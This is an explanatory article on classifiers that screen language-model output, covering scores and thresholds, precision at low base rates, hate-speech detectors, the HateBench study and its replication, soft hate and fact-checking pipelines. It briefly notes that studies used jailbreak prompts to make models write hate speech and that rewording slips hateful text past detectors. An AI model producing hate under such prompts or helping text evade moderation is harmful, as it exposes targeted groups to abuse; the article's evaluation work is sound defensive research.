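# Content-level classifiers for detecting harmful language model outputs, and the data they need

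## What is a content-level classifier, and what does its score mean?

A content-level classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful, regardless of who or what wrote it. AI companies and online platforms use these classifiers to check the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people can get these models to write abuse, scams, false news or instructions for making weapons. The main kinds are hate-speech detectors, fact-checking systems and general safety classifiers, which cover many kinds of harm. Many general safety classifiers are themselves language models. Engineers call a model that checks another model's inputs or outputs a guard model.

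Building a classifier requires a policy, which is a set of written rules for what counts as harmful content, and example texts that people or other models have labelled according to that policy. The classifier learns from these examples to predict the labels of new texts. It outputs each prediction as a number, called the score.

### From text to score to action

Suppose a chatbot writes a friendly message that claims to be from a bank and asks the reader to confirm a six-digit code. The message contains no rude words or threats, so a list of forbidden words would let it through. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about polite answers that give detailed instructions for a crime. To catch such outputs, a check has to consider the meaning of the whole text.

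The classifier first turns the message into one or more scores. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm instructions and illicit activity. Each score comes with a yes-or-no flag that depends on a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. OpenAI does not publish its thresholds. The highest category score can serve as a single score for the text, as it does in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*.

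The same score from two classifiers can mean different things, because a score's meaning depends on what the classifier learned to predict. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish classifier trained on 6,885 texts that more than 1,500 volunteers rated, with seven or eight ratings for each text. The classifier learned to predict the share of raters who would put a text in each of five categories, so a hate score of 0.66 is an estimate that two in three raters would call the text hateful. The score does not measure how bad the text is or how likely it is to hurt somebody. Other developers train on yes-or-no labels, and their scores reflect how closely a text resembles the examples labelled harmful.

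The choice of threshold matters as much as the quality of the score. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service for screening messages, on synthetic messages about fraud, gambling and bullying. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. On the English gambling messages, the service gave every harmful text a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet its recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful texts. A better threshold on the same scores would have caught them all with no false alarms, at least on that test set. When Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages three times, 74 of them did not get the same decision all three times.

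The operator can then block the flagged text, have the model rewrite it, or send it to a human moderator. Many chatbots show a stock apology when text is blocked, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes. Bielik Guard's developers want a flag for self-harm to bring up a crisis helpline, because they believe people who write about suicide need support rather than silence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder kind of block. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, the system hands the request to Opus 5, which is less skilled in biology, and the user still gets an answer.

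### Three different things a defender can check

A content-level classifier classifies text only by what it says. It should classify a fake bank message the same way whether the writer was a swindler, a chatbot responding to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse), or a model that someone had tampered with. The usual term for this is method-agnostic.

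A provenance detector judges whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful. It should flag a birthday poem written by a chatbot but not a death threat typed by a person. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve of these detectors. Like content-level classifiers, they give each text a score and compare it with a threshold, but a false alarm is a human-written text that the detector attributes to a machine.

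A defender can also use a method-level detector, which looks for traces of one particular attack. One example detects knowledge editing, in which an attacker changes a specific fact that a model states by altering a few of its weights or supplying text in its prompt. Such a detector can catch a tampered model even if its false statements look harmless, but it would miss a jailbreak, which leaves no traces of editing.

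### Who runs the classifier

A company that offers a model over the internet can put a classifier between the model and the user. Because the company controls the computers the model runs on, it can see every output and the request that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system of this kind, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks each answer in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing, and if it flags the answer, it stops the rest.

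The provider also chooses whose traffic to filter and how strictly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without a content-level classifier, because the classifier is a separate piece of software. A developer may publish a good guard model alongside the main one, but using it is voluntary, and people seeking harmful outputs have the least reason to use it.

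The remaining place to check the text is where it arrives, such as a social network, message service or comment section. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where the model's provider can check the text and one where only the platform can. In the first, users have published custom versions of ChatGPT built to produce hate speech, including one named "Hate". These run on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI can check every output. In the second, bots used GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board, to write 15,000 posts in a single day, about a tenth of everything on the platform. Only the platform could have stopped those posts. A platform in that position sees neither the prompt nor the model's weights, and usually does not know whether a model was involved. It does have the text, which is all a content-level classifier needs. Many platforms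 buy the classifier from an outside supplier.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An invented example shows how to read the error rates. A provider's model writes 1,000,000 outputs, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful, is then 0.1%.

The provider's classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, so its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 10,890 flagged texts, 900 are harmful, so the classifier's precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is about 8%. A moderator who spent one minute on each flagged text would need more than 180 hours to review them all.

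If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and recall stays at 90%, the classifier catches the same number of harmful outputs. But false flags drop to about 500, so precision rises to about 64%.

The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). With base rate p, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × F).

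When harm is rare, p is tiny and 1 − p is close to 1, so false positives far outnumber true ones unless F is also tiny. As a rule of thumb, most flags are correct only if the false positive rate is below the base rate times the recall, which is about 0.09% in the example. A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flag is 99% likely to be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, does not reveal this problem. The classifier with the 1% false positive rate is right 99% of the time, but a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. But F1 still depends on the base rate, because precision does. The table shows how the same classifier, with 90% recall throughout, performs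 where harm is more or less common.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | F1 at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 | 64% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.90 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 | 99.9% |

The bottom row is the typical research test set, half harmful and half harmless. The top row is closer to a general chatbot on an ordinary day. During a bot flood, a platform may be in the 10% row, where the same classifier that gave its moderators too many false alarms the week before works well.

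### Balanced tests and live traffic

Researchers have a good reason to use balanced test sets. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would have to label a million random texts to collect a thousand harmful ones. But the headline F1 then describes how the classifier performs when half of the texts are harmful.

In Tuzhykov's study, Tuteliq Detect reached F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.96 on balanced English sets. For a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov cautiously estimated its precision at between 8% and 20%, depending on the kind of harm. The estimate is cautious because the test sets were small. For three of the six kinds, the service made no false flags, but with little more than a hundred harmless texts per kind, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. Test sets this small cannot establish the very low rates needed for live traffic. To be reasonably sure of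 a rate below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless texts with no false flags.

Measurements on real traffic are consistent with this arithmetic. Wróbel and colleagues ran several classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. Precision is calculated the same way for prompts as for outputs. The smaller version of Bielik Guard flagged 85 prompts, and human annotators agreed with 66 of the flags, a precision of 78%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a multilingual guard model, flagged 581 prompts, and annotators applying that model's own policy also agreed with 66, a precision of 11%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B had a precision of 8%. Because the annotators looked only at prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, nobody knows how many harmful prompts all of the classifiers missed. Precision on live traffic is fairly easy to measure, but measuring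 recall takes a lot of work because it means searching through everything the classifiers let pass.

Even the ranking of classifiers can change between the two settings. *Baszta* (2026), a later paper on Polish classifiers, compares its results with these. One of its test sets is 43.7% harmful, and another contains only harmful texts. A detector that flags many texts does well on these sets, and on the all-harmful set it cannot produce a false positive. On real prompts, the same tendency greatly lowers its precision. Each ranking is correct for the texts it was measured on, but neither shows that one model is better overall.

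Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because it does not depend on the base rate, it cannot show how precision will change with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence against impersonation at several base rates, and precision changes by more than a factor of ten while the area under the curve stays the same. Since operators seldom know their base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

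The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts a classifier receives. Tuteliq Detect wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages that Tuzhykov had made by removing the harmful element from a scam or a threat, but none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects. Shen and colleagues tested hate-speech detectors on text from language models. The precision and recall of their best performer, TweetHate, imply a false positive rate of about 8.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would then be correct. But the harmless texts in that test were all about ethnic, religious and other identity groups. Such texts are the hardest for a hate-speech detector, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags. An operator can find out how many fewer only by measuring on its own traffic.

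### Moving the threshold

An operator can easily reduce a classifier's false flags by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful content. The first version of Bielik Guard was too sensitive to anything about crime, so for the second version the developers raised the threshold without retraining the model. For the smaller model, false flags on the 3,000 real prompts fell from 36 to 19. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The developers accepted the lower recall because users who see too many false alarms lose trust in a safety feature and may turn it off.

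Many developers now decide how many false flags they can accept, set the threshold to match, and then measure how much harmful content the classifier still catches. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its guard model, when allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items, catches 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests, while the next best models catch about 66% of each. But a 5% limit is loose for a busy service. In the invented example, it would allow almost 50,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

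Cunningham and colleagues used a far stricter limit. They set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. When they ran the finished system silently on a month of live Claude traffic, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier published system. These rates include correct flags as well as wrong ones, but because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate.

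The method uses two thresholds. A classifier that needs very little compute scores everything and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, which needs more compute and contributes to the final score. The first check alone never triggers a refusal, so its threshold can be low and its precision poor. Harm is then much more common in the texts that reach the second classifier. If 950 of the 1,000 harmful texts in the example were among the 55,000 passed on, the base rate at the second check would be 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Precision improves less than the formula suggests, because the harmless texts that get this far are the ones that look harmful.

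The precision an operator needs depends on what a flag triggers and how serious the harm could be. A precision of eight per cent is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but indefensible if it closes the user's account. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones, because it judged that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and users with innocent questions would still get an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports a similar choice for a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

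An operator that wants fewer false flags without more missed harm has to improve the classifier itself. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to spell out harmless uses in detail, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, and the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5.2 followed in November. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic calls its safeguards as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocked requests are easy to count, but to confirm that recall held up on live traffic, somebody has to label a sample of the requests that the classifier let through.

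## How do hate-speech detectors work, and how well do they judge text written by language models?

Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or another part of their identity, though definitions differ in the details. Platforms used programs to detect it long before chatbots existed, so most detectors were trained on posts that people wrote. They now also have to judge text from language models.

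### From a post to a probability

Most hate-speech detectors use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors built on several common encoders, including BERT (110 million parameters) and its successors RoBERTa (125 million) and DeBERTa-v3 (184 million). These encoders are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, which have billions of parameters, and need less computing power.

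The program first splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token in front of them. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. A word has the same starting vector wherever it appears. In each layer, the encoder updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens, using the text to calculate how much weight to give each one. By the last layer, the vector for "gay" in "proud to be gay" differs from its vector in an insult.

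By then the special token's vector has taken in information from the whole post. A classification layer multiplies each of its 768 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a single number z. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses this design for the encoders it tests. The logistic function then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If z is 0, p is 0.5. If z is 1.4, p is about 0.80. This probability is the detector's score.

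### Training on labelled posts

An encoder already has some general knowledge of language, because its developers trained it to predict hidden words in large amounts of web text. To make a detector, developers continue the training on posts that annotators have labelled, a step called fine-tuning. For each post, the training program compares the detector's probability p with the label y, which is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. It measures the error with the cross-entropy loss:

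L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

If the detector gives a post a 0.80 probability of being hateful, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, when the post is labeled "hateful" and −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, when it is labeled "harmless". The loss is much larger for confident mistakes. A harmless post with a score of 0.99 has a loss of about 4.61.

The program then slightly adjusts the weights in the classification layer, and usually those in the encoder too, to reduce the average loss. How strongly one post pushes z up or down depends on p − y. In the example, a "harmless" label pushes z down with a strength of 0.80, while a "hateful" label pushes it up with a strength of only 0.20, because the detector was already mostly right.

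Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to hatred. If most of the training posts that mention gay people are hateful, the word "gay" will raise the score by itself. *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) reviews several studies that found words such as "gay" and "black" raising detectors' scores regardless of the rest of the sentence.

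### Word lists and prompted models

Simpler methods came first. A keyword list flags every post that contains a listed word, including posts that quote an insult to object to it, and misses hate that avoids those words. Early machine-learning detectors added together a learned weight for each word, but they still largely ignored how the words in a sentence relate. Röttger reports that on one widely used set of posts, macro-averaged F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts) rose from about 74% with weighted words to 88% with BERT.

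The gain is sometimes smaller. On posts from the social networks Gab and Reddit, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) found a macro-averaged F1 of 0.874 for a weighted-word model, 0.902 for RoBERTa and 0.912 for gpt-oss-20b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

An operator can also give a large language model a definition of hate speech and a post, and prompt it to output yes or no. This requires no training or labelled posts, and the operator can change the policy by rewriting the prompt. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes BERT-style encoders as still dominant in hate-speech detection, but they may have lost that lead. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder that had an average F1 of 78.1% on four benchmarks, three of human posts and one of model-written text. They describe this as approaching the results of prompted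 commercial models.

Prompted models often disagree with one another about what to remove, according to work by Fasching and Lelkes cited in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026). They also cost more than fine-tuned encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimated that sorting a million news items by topic would cost about $6 to $10 with a fine-tuned encoder and $276 to $1,272 with prompted commercial models. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues counted 375 million public tweets for one day in September 2022 in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). At the same prices per item, checking them all would cost between $2,000 and $4,000 with an encoder, and between $100,000 and $480,000 with a prompted model.

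### HateBench

Shen and colleagues tested whether detectors like these work on model-written text. They wrote six short prompts about each of 34 identity groups, three asking for something good or neutral about the group and three for something toxic, harmful or negative. They sent every prompt three times to six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. Since most of these models usually refuse to write hate speech, the researchers also sent the prompts inside each of two known jailbreak prompts. They labelled the resulting 11,016 outputs by hand and removed 3,178 refusals, which left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts, 7,838 in total.

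They ran eight detectors on these texts. Two are commercial services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, which is now due to close. The other six are open encoder models. The table shows their macro-averaged F1 scores on all the model-written texts, on the texts from three of the six language models that generated them, and on a separate set of human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

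| Detector | All model-written texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | OPT | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.595 |
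| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.706 | 0.543 |

Every detector did better on the model-written texts than on the human posts, although most were trained on human posts. Shen and colleagues point out that the human posts are more varied and partly overlap with the model-written ones. The prompts probably matter too. A model told to "say something toxic" about a named group tends to name the group and insult it openly, which makes the hate easy to detect. Someone running a real campaign would want posts that sound like ordinary users, and models can write those. When Zhang and colleagues had models write in the voices of many different characters, human judges mistook 59% of the texts for human writing.

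Newer detectors do not score much higher on the HateBench texts. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety classifier, reached an F1 of 0.855 for hateful texts. TweetHate's F1 for hateful texts works out at 0.848. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of only 0.555 on the collection of human posts that Shen and colleagues used.

Scores also varied widely around the averages, depending on which group a text was about. On model-written text, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians, and Llama Guard 3's ranged from 0.635 for texts about straight people to 0.928 for texts about Christians.

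### Why the scores fell on GPT-4 text

In HateBench, detectors scored much lower on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Perspective fell from 0.878 to 0.621 and OpenAI's service from 0.905 to 0.658. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. GPT-4's texts were harder to read and had a more varied vocabulary, which may have made them harder to classify. Profanity was also more common in its harmless texts, appearing in 53% of them, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. One GPT-4 text used a string of expletives to praise women's talent for multitasking, and OpenAI's detector flagged it as hate.

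Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4. Together with the F1 scores and the number of texts, this implies that Perspective caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. That suggests its problem was false alarms, and not, as the researchers conclude, difficulty recognising hate speech from more capable models. It flagged roughly 390 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts. Swearing is probably the reason, since about 385 of the harmless texts contained profanity, though these need not be the same texts that Perspective flagged.

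Much of that swearing came from the experiment, because both jailbreak prompts told the model to swear constantly. GPT-4 evidently did so even when asked for a compliment. The result still reveals a real weakness, since many people swear without hating anybody, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 writes without being told to swear.

The share of hateful texts also fell, from about 72% for GPT-3.5 to 31% for GPT-4, because GPT-4 refused more often. Even if Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, this change would have lowered its F1 to about 0.84. The change in mix therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.26 drop, and false flags account for most of the rest.

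### The replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They reran the detectors on the original texts, then generated a new set with the same prompts. The new set includes outputs from three more models: GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Most of the results held on the original texts. TweetHate was again the best detector, with an F1 of 0.844, and seven of the eight original detectors scored within about 0.03 of their published results. The exception was Detoxify (Unbiased), which rose from 0.730 to 0.811. Its precision and recall both increased, which a different threshold alone is unlikely to cause, so a newer version of the software probably contributed.

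Some apparent changes come from different scoring. Becker and colleagues report an F1 of 0.933 for Perspective on GPT-3.5 text, compared with the original 0.878. But they count only the F1 for hateful texts, and the original predictions also score about 0.93 on that measure. On GPT-4 text, the same measure gives 0.613, so the large drop remains. This version of F1 is also more sensitive to the mix of hateful and non-hateful texts. With error rates unchanged, the difference in mix alone would lower Perspective's score from 0.93 to about 0.80.

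The original study did not state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from the published scores. They also tried every possible threshold for each detector. For TweetHate, LFTW and the two Detoxify models, F1 hardly changed over a wide range. For Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model, F1 had a clear peak and fell steeply on both sides. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain worked well only within a narrow range of low thresholds.

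A default threshold of 0.5 would therefore work well for some detectors and badly for others. To pick hateful texts for a later experiment, the original researchers had used thresholds of 0.5 for TweetHate, 0.356 for Perspective and 0.055 for OpenAI's older service. A score of 0.1 counted as hateful on OpenAI's scale but clearly harmless on the other two. For their own evaluation, Becker and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the test texts. Operators cannot do this because live traffic has no labels, so they should expect somewhat worse results.

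A threshold that is best on average can still be bad for one group. With the new thresholds, every detector except BERT-HateXplain wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that said gay people are awesome and the writer was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues report 87 correct and 508 false flags for Perspective, but the exact numbers are doubtful because neither version of the benchmark contains that many texts about gay people. The problem was absent from the original results, so the team attributes it to their own thresholds.

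However, the detectors had this sensitivity from the start. Shen and colleagues had replaced each word in 1,000 texts with a placeholder, one at a time, to see how much the scores changed. The most influential word for Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's detector was "gay". A high threshold can hide this reliance on the word, which becomes visible when the threshold is lowered.

The replication found lower scores on human posts than the original study. Perspective's F1 was 0.484, down from 0.679, and TweetHate's was 0.663, down from 0.742. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, but both teams agree that human posts are harder to classify than model-written text.

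The two teams disagree about jailbroken outputs. Shen and colleagues found that detectors did about as well on them as on ordinary outputs, or slightly better. Becker and colleagues report that every detector did worse on them, with gaps of at least 0.1 in F1. But they also report that BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on the ordinary outputs, which suggests the opposite. In their new set, 66% of the jailbroken texts were hateful, compared with 17% of the ordinary ones, and a difference that large changes F1 by itself. It remains unclear whether a jailbreak makes the resulting text harder to judge.

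### Are newer models harder to judge?

The evidence is weak for both teams' claim that detectors do worse on newer models. In the original study it rests on GPT-4 alone, and TweetHate, one of the better detectors, scored only slightly lower on GPT-4 text (0.824) than on GPT-3.5 text (0.840). TweetHate did worst on OPT, a small model from May 2022 that often produced rambling fragments. Annotators also agreed least on OPT's texts. If newer or more capable models produced text that was harder to judge, OPT's should have been among the easiest.

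The replication could not measure how well detectors catch hate speech from newer OpenAI models, because GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced none under the old prompts. GPT-4, which had produced 321 hateful texts for the first study, also produced none this time, and only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts, more than any other model. Becker and colleagues write that performance on models such as GPT-5 is significantly worse, but they had no hateful GPT-5 text to test.

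The missing hate speech shows only that those models resisted two old jailbreak prompts. With different prompts, Zhang and colleagues got about 110,000 usable texts from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, and their automated judges labelled 3.6% of them hateful.

The labels for the new texts are another weak point. A person labelled every text in the original study, but GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all of the new texts in the replication. OpenAI's newest moderation model came first on the new set, with an F1 of 0.891. Becker and colleagues suspect that it did so well partly because OpenAI also made the labeller.

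To test the claim properly, researchers would need equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from many old and new models, written without instructions to swear and labelled by people. So far the data support the narrower conclusion that several popular detectors misclassify swearing as hate speech, and that some models swear more than others when prompted to.

### A day of real tweets

Swearing causes the same problem in real tweets. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues, trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, a representative sample of one day on Twitter in eight languages, and found only 0.29% hateful. The tweets all predate ChatGPT, but the results also matter for machine-written posts because a platform's detector has to handle them together with human ones.

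For each language, the team tried every threshold on the best available detector, and none gave both high precision and high recall. Most false positives were tweets that were rude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores. The large language model GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. It also gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so there was no threshold to adjust.

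The scores were still useful for sorting. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a moderator who read just the highest-scoring ones would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 at random. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors to select content for human moderators, who then decide what to remove.

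### Hate without slurs

These tests mostly measure how well detectors catch hate that nobody has tried to disguise. Both HateBench teams found that deliberate rewording often gets hateful texts past even the best detectors. Hate can also escape detection because it is worded politely. Implicit hate speech expresses hostility through sarcasm, metaphor or insinuation instead of slurs and threats, and *Sledgehammer or Scalpel* (2026) notes that the filters platforms use against explicit hate often miss it.

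*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) measured how much detectors miss. The researchers took 16,426 hateful posts from existing collections and identified the hostile view behind each one. A language model then rewrote that view as a reasonable-sounding argument, which the researchers call soft hate. A typical argument appeals to a widely shared value, such as public safety, and adds a claim about a group, leaving readers to conclude that the group should be kept out. The researchers also made two subtler versions of each text, one that avoids naming the group directly and one that also disguises the hostility. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged.

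| Detector | Original hateful posts | Soft hate | Group not named | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three encoders | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Average of three guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |

The encoders did worst, though one of the three lowered their average by catching only 25% of the original posts and none of the soft hate. The other two caught an average of 73% of the original posts, but only 25% of the soft hate and 10% of the subtlest version. The prompted models held up better. On hate of this kind, paying for a large model improves detection more than the close averages on older benchmarks suggest.

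These percentages need to be interpreted with caution. The benchmark scores detectors only on hateful texts, so a program that flagged everything would get 100%. Gemma 3 4B may lead partly because it flags too much. Su and colleagues also discarded generated texts that a safety filter flagged, which left texts that automated filters tend to miss. Human checkers agreed that the soft-hate texts were hostile in 85% of cases, but in only 64% for the subtlest version, so some of the detectors' "misses" on that version may be correct.

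In a further experiment, Su and colleagues gave three of the prompted models the unstated step in the argument along with the text, for example that the group harms the community. The model Qwen3-4B then flagged 92.4% of the texts in the subtlest version, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out what a text implies. That is plausible, but the added sentence is itself openly hostile, so the model might have flagged the text because of that sentence alone.

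Detectors performed worst on texts about politics and social class, where hostility often takes the form of a policy proposal. A stricter detector would catch more of these hostile proposals, but it would probably also flag ordinary arguments about immigration or welfare.

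## How do fact-checking systems work, and at which stage do they fail?

An automated fact-checking system searches for evidence outside the text and compares the two, because the wording of a claim such as "The bridge closed in March" doesn't show whether it is true. A hate-speech detector, by contrast, can usually work from the post alone. Fact-checking systems look only for falsehood, so they would not flag an accurate recipe for a poison.

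Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, list the usual stages: find the claims worth checking, see whether somebody has already checked them, gather evidence, judge each claim against the evidence, and write a short explanation. A chatbot's answer usually contains many claims, so the system also has to split it into individual claims at the start and combine the verdicts at the end.

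### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented town:

> Eastford closed the Marlow Bridge in March 2026 after inspectors found cracks in it. The city has spent nothing on its upkeep since 2015. Mayor Dana Holt owns part of the local ferry company. Accidents on the ferry have halved since 2024. The whole affair is a disgrace.

The system first rewrites the paragraph as claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. The first sentence contains two claims, one about the closure and one about the cracks. In the second sentence, "its upkeep" becomes "the upkeep of the Marlow Bridge". Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a language model to split 170 chatbot answers this way and got about 11 claims per answer. The questions the chatbots answered came from misleading information that had circulated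 on Japanese social media.

Next, the system drops claims that are not worth checking. "The whole affair is a disgrace", for example, is an opinion, so no evidence could prove it true or false. Nine percent of the claims that Niwa and colleagues extracted were of this kind.

For each remaining claim, the system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, called the judge, which assigns the claim one of four verdicts.

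| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eastford closed the Marlow Bridge in March 2026 | A notice on the city's website | Supported |
| Inspectors found cracks in the bridge | The inspection report | Supported |
| Eastford has spent nothing on the bridge's upkeep since 2015 | City accounts showing $2 million for repairs in 2019 | Refuted |
| The mayor owns part of the ferry company | Nothing about the company's owners | Not enough evidence |
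| Ferry accidents have halved since 2024 | Four accidents in 2024 and two in 2025, but none in the ten years before | Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |

Niwa and colleagues found that showing the judge the whole answer along with the claim misled all four small open models they tested. The models tended to treat the rest of the answer as support for the claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, called 93% of claims supported when it saw the whole answer, up from 54%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim.

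Finally, the system combines the verdicts into one decision about the text. A strict rule flags the text if the judge refutes any claim, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of claims. If a judge wrongly refutes 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, of answers that contain eleven claims, all of them true. A more lenient rule flags the text only if the judge refutes a large share of its claims, which lets a serious falsehood through if the text also contains enough true claims.

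Giving more weight to important claims would be a sensible compromise, although models judge those claims least accurately. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data directly answered the user's question. All six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these claims than on the supplementary ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three models.

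### Finding the evidence

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. The standard formula, BM25, corrects for the length of the passage and gives rare words more weight, so "Marlow" counts for much more than "city". Keyword search misses passages that use different words from the claim, such as accounts that list "maintenance of river crossings".

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, uses an encoder to turn the claim and every passage into vectors, and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the claim's. This can match "upkeep" with "maintenance", but if the claim is about one bridge, it may also return pages about the upkeep of other bridges.

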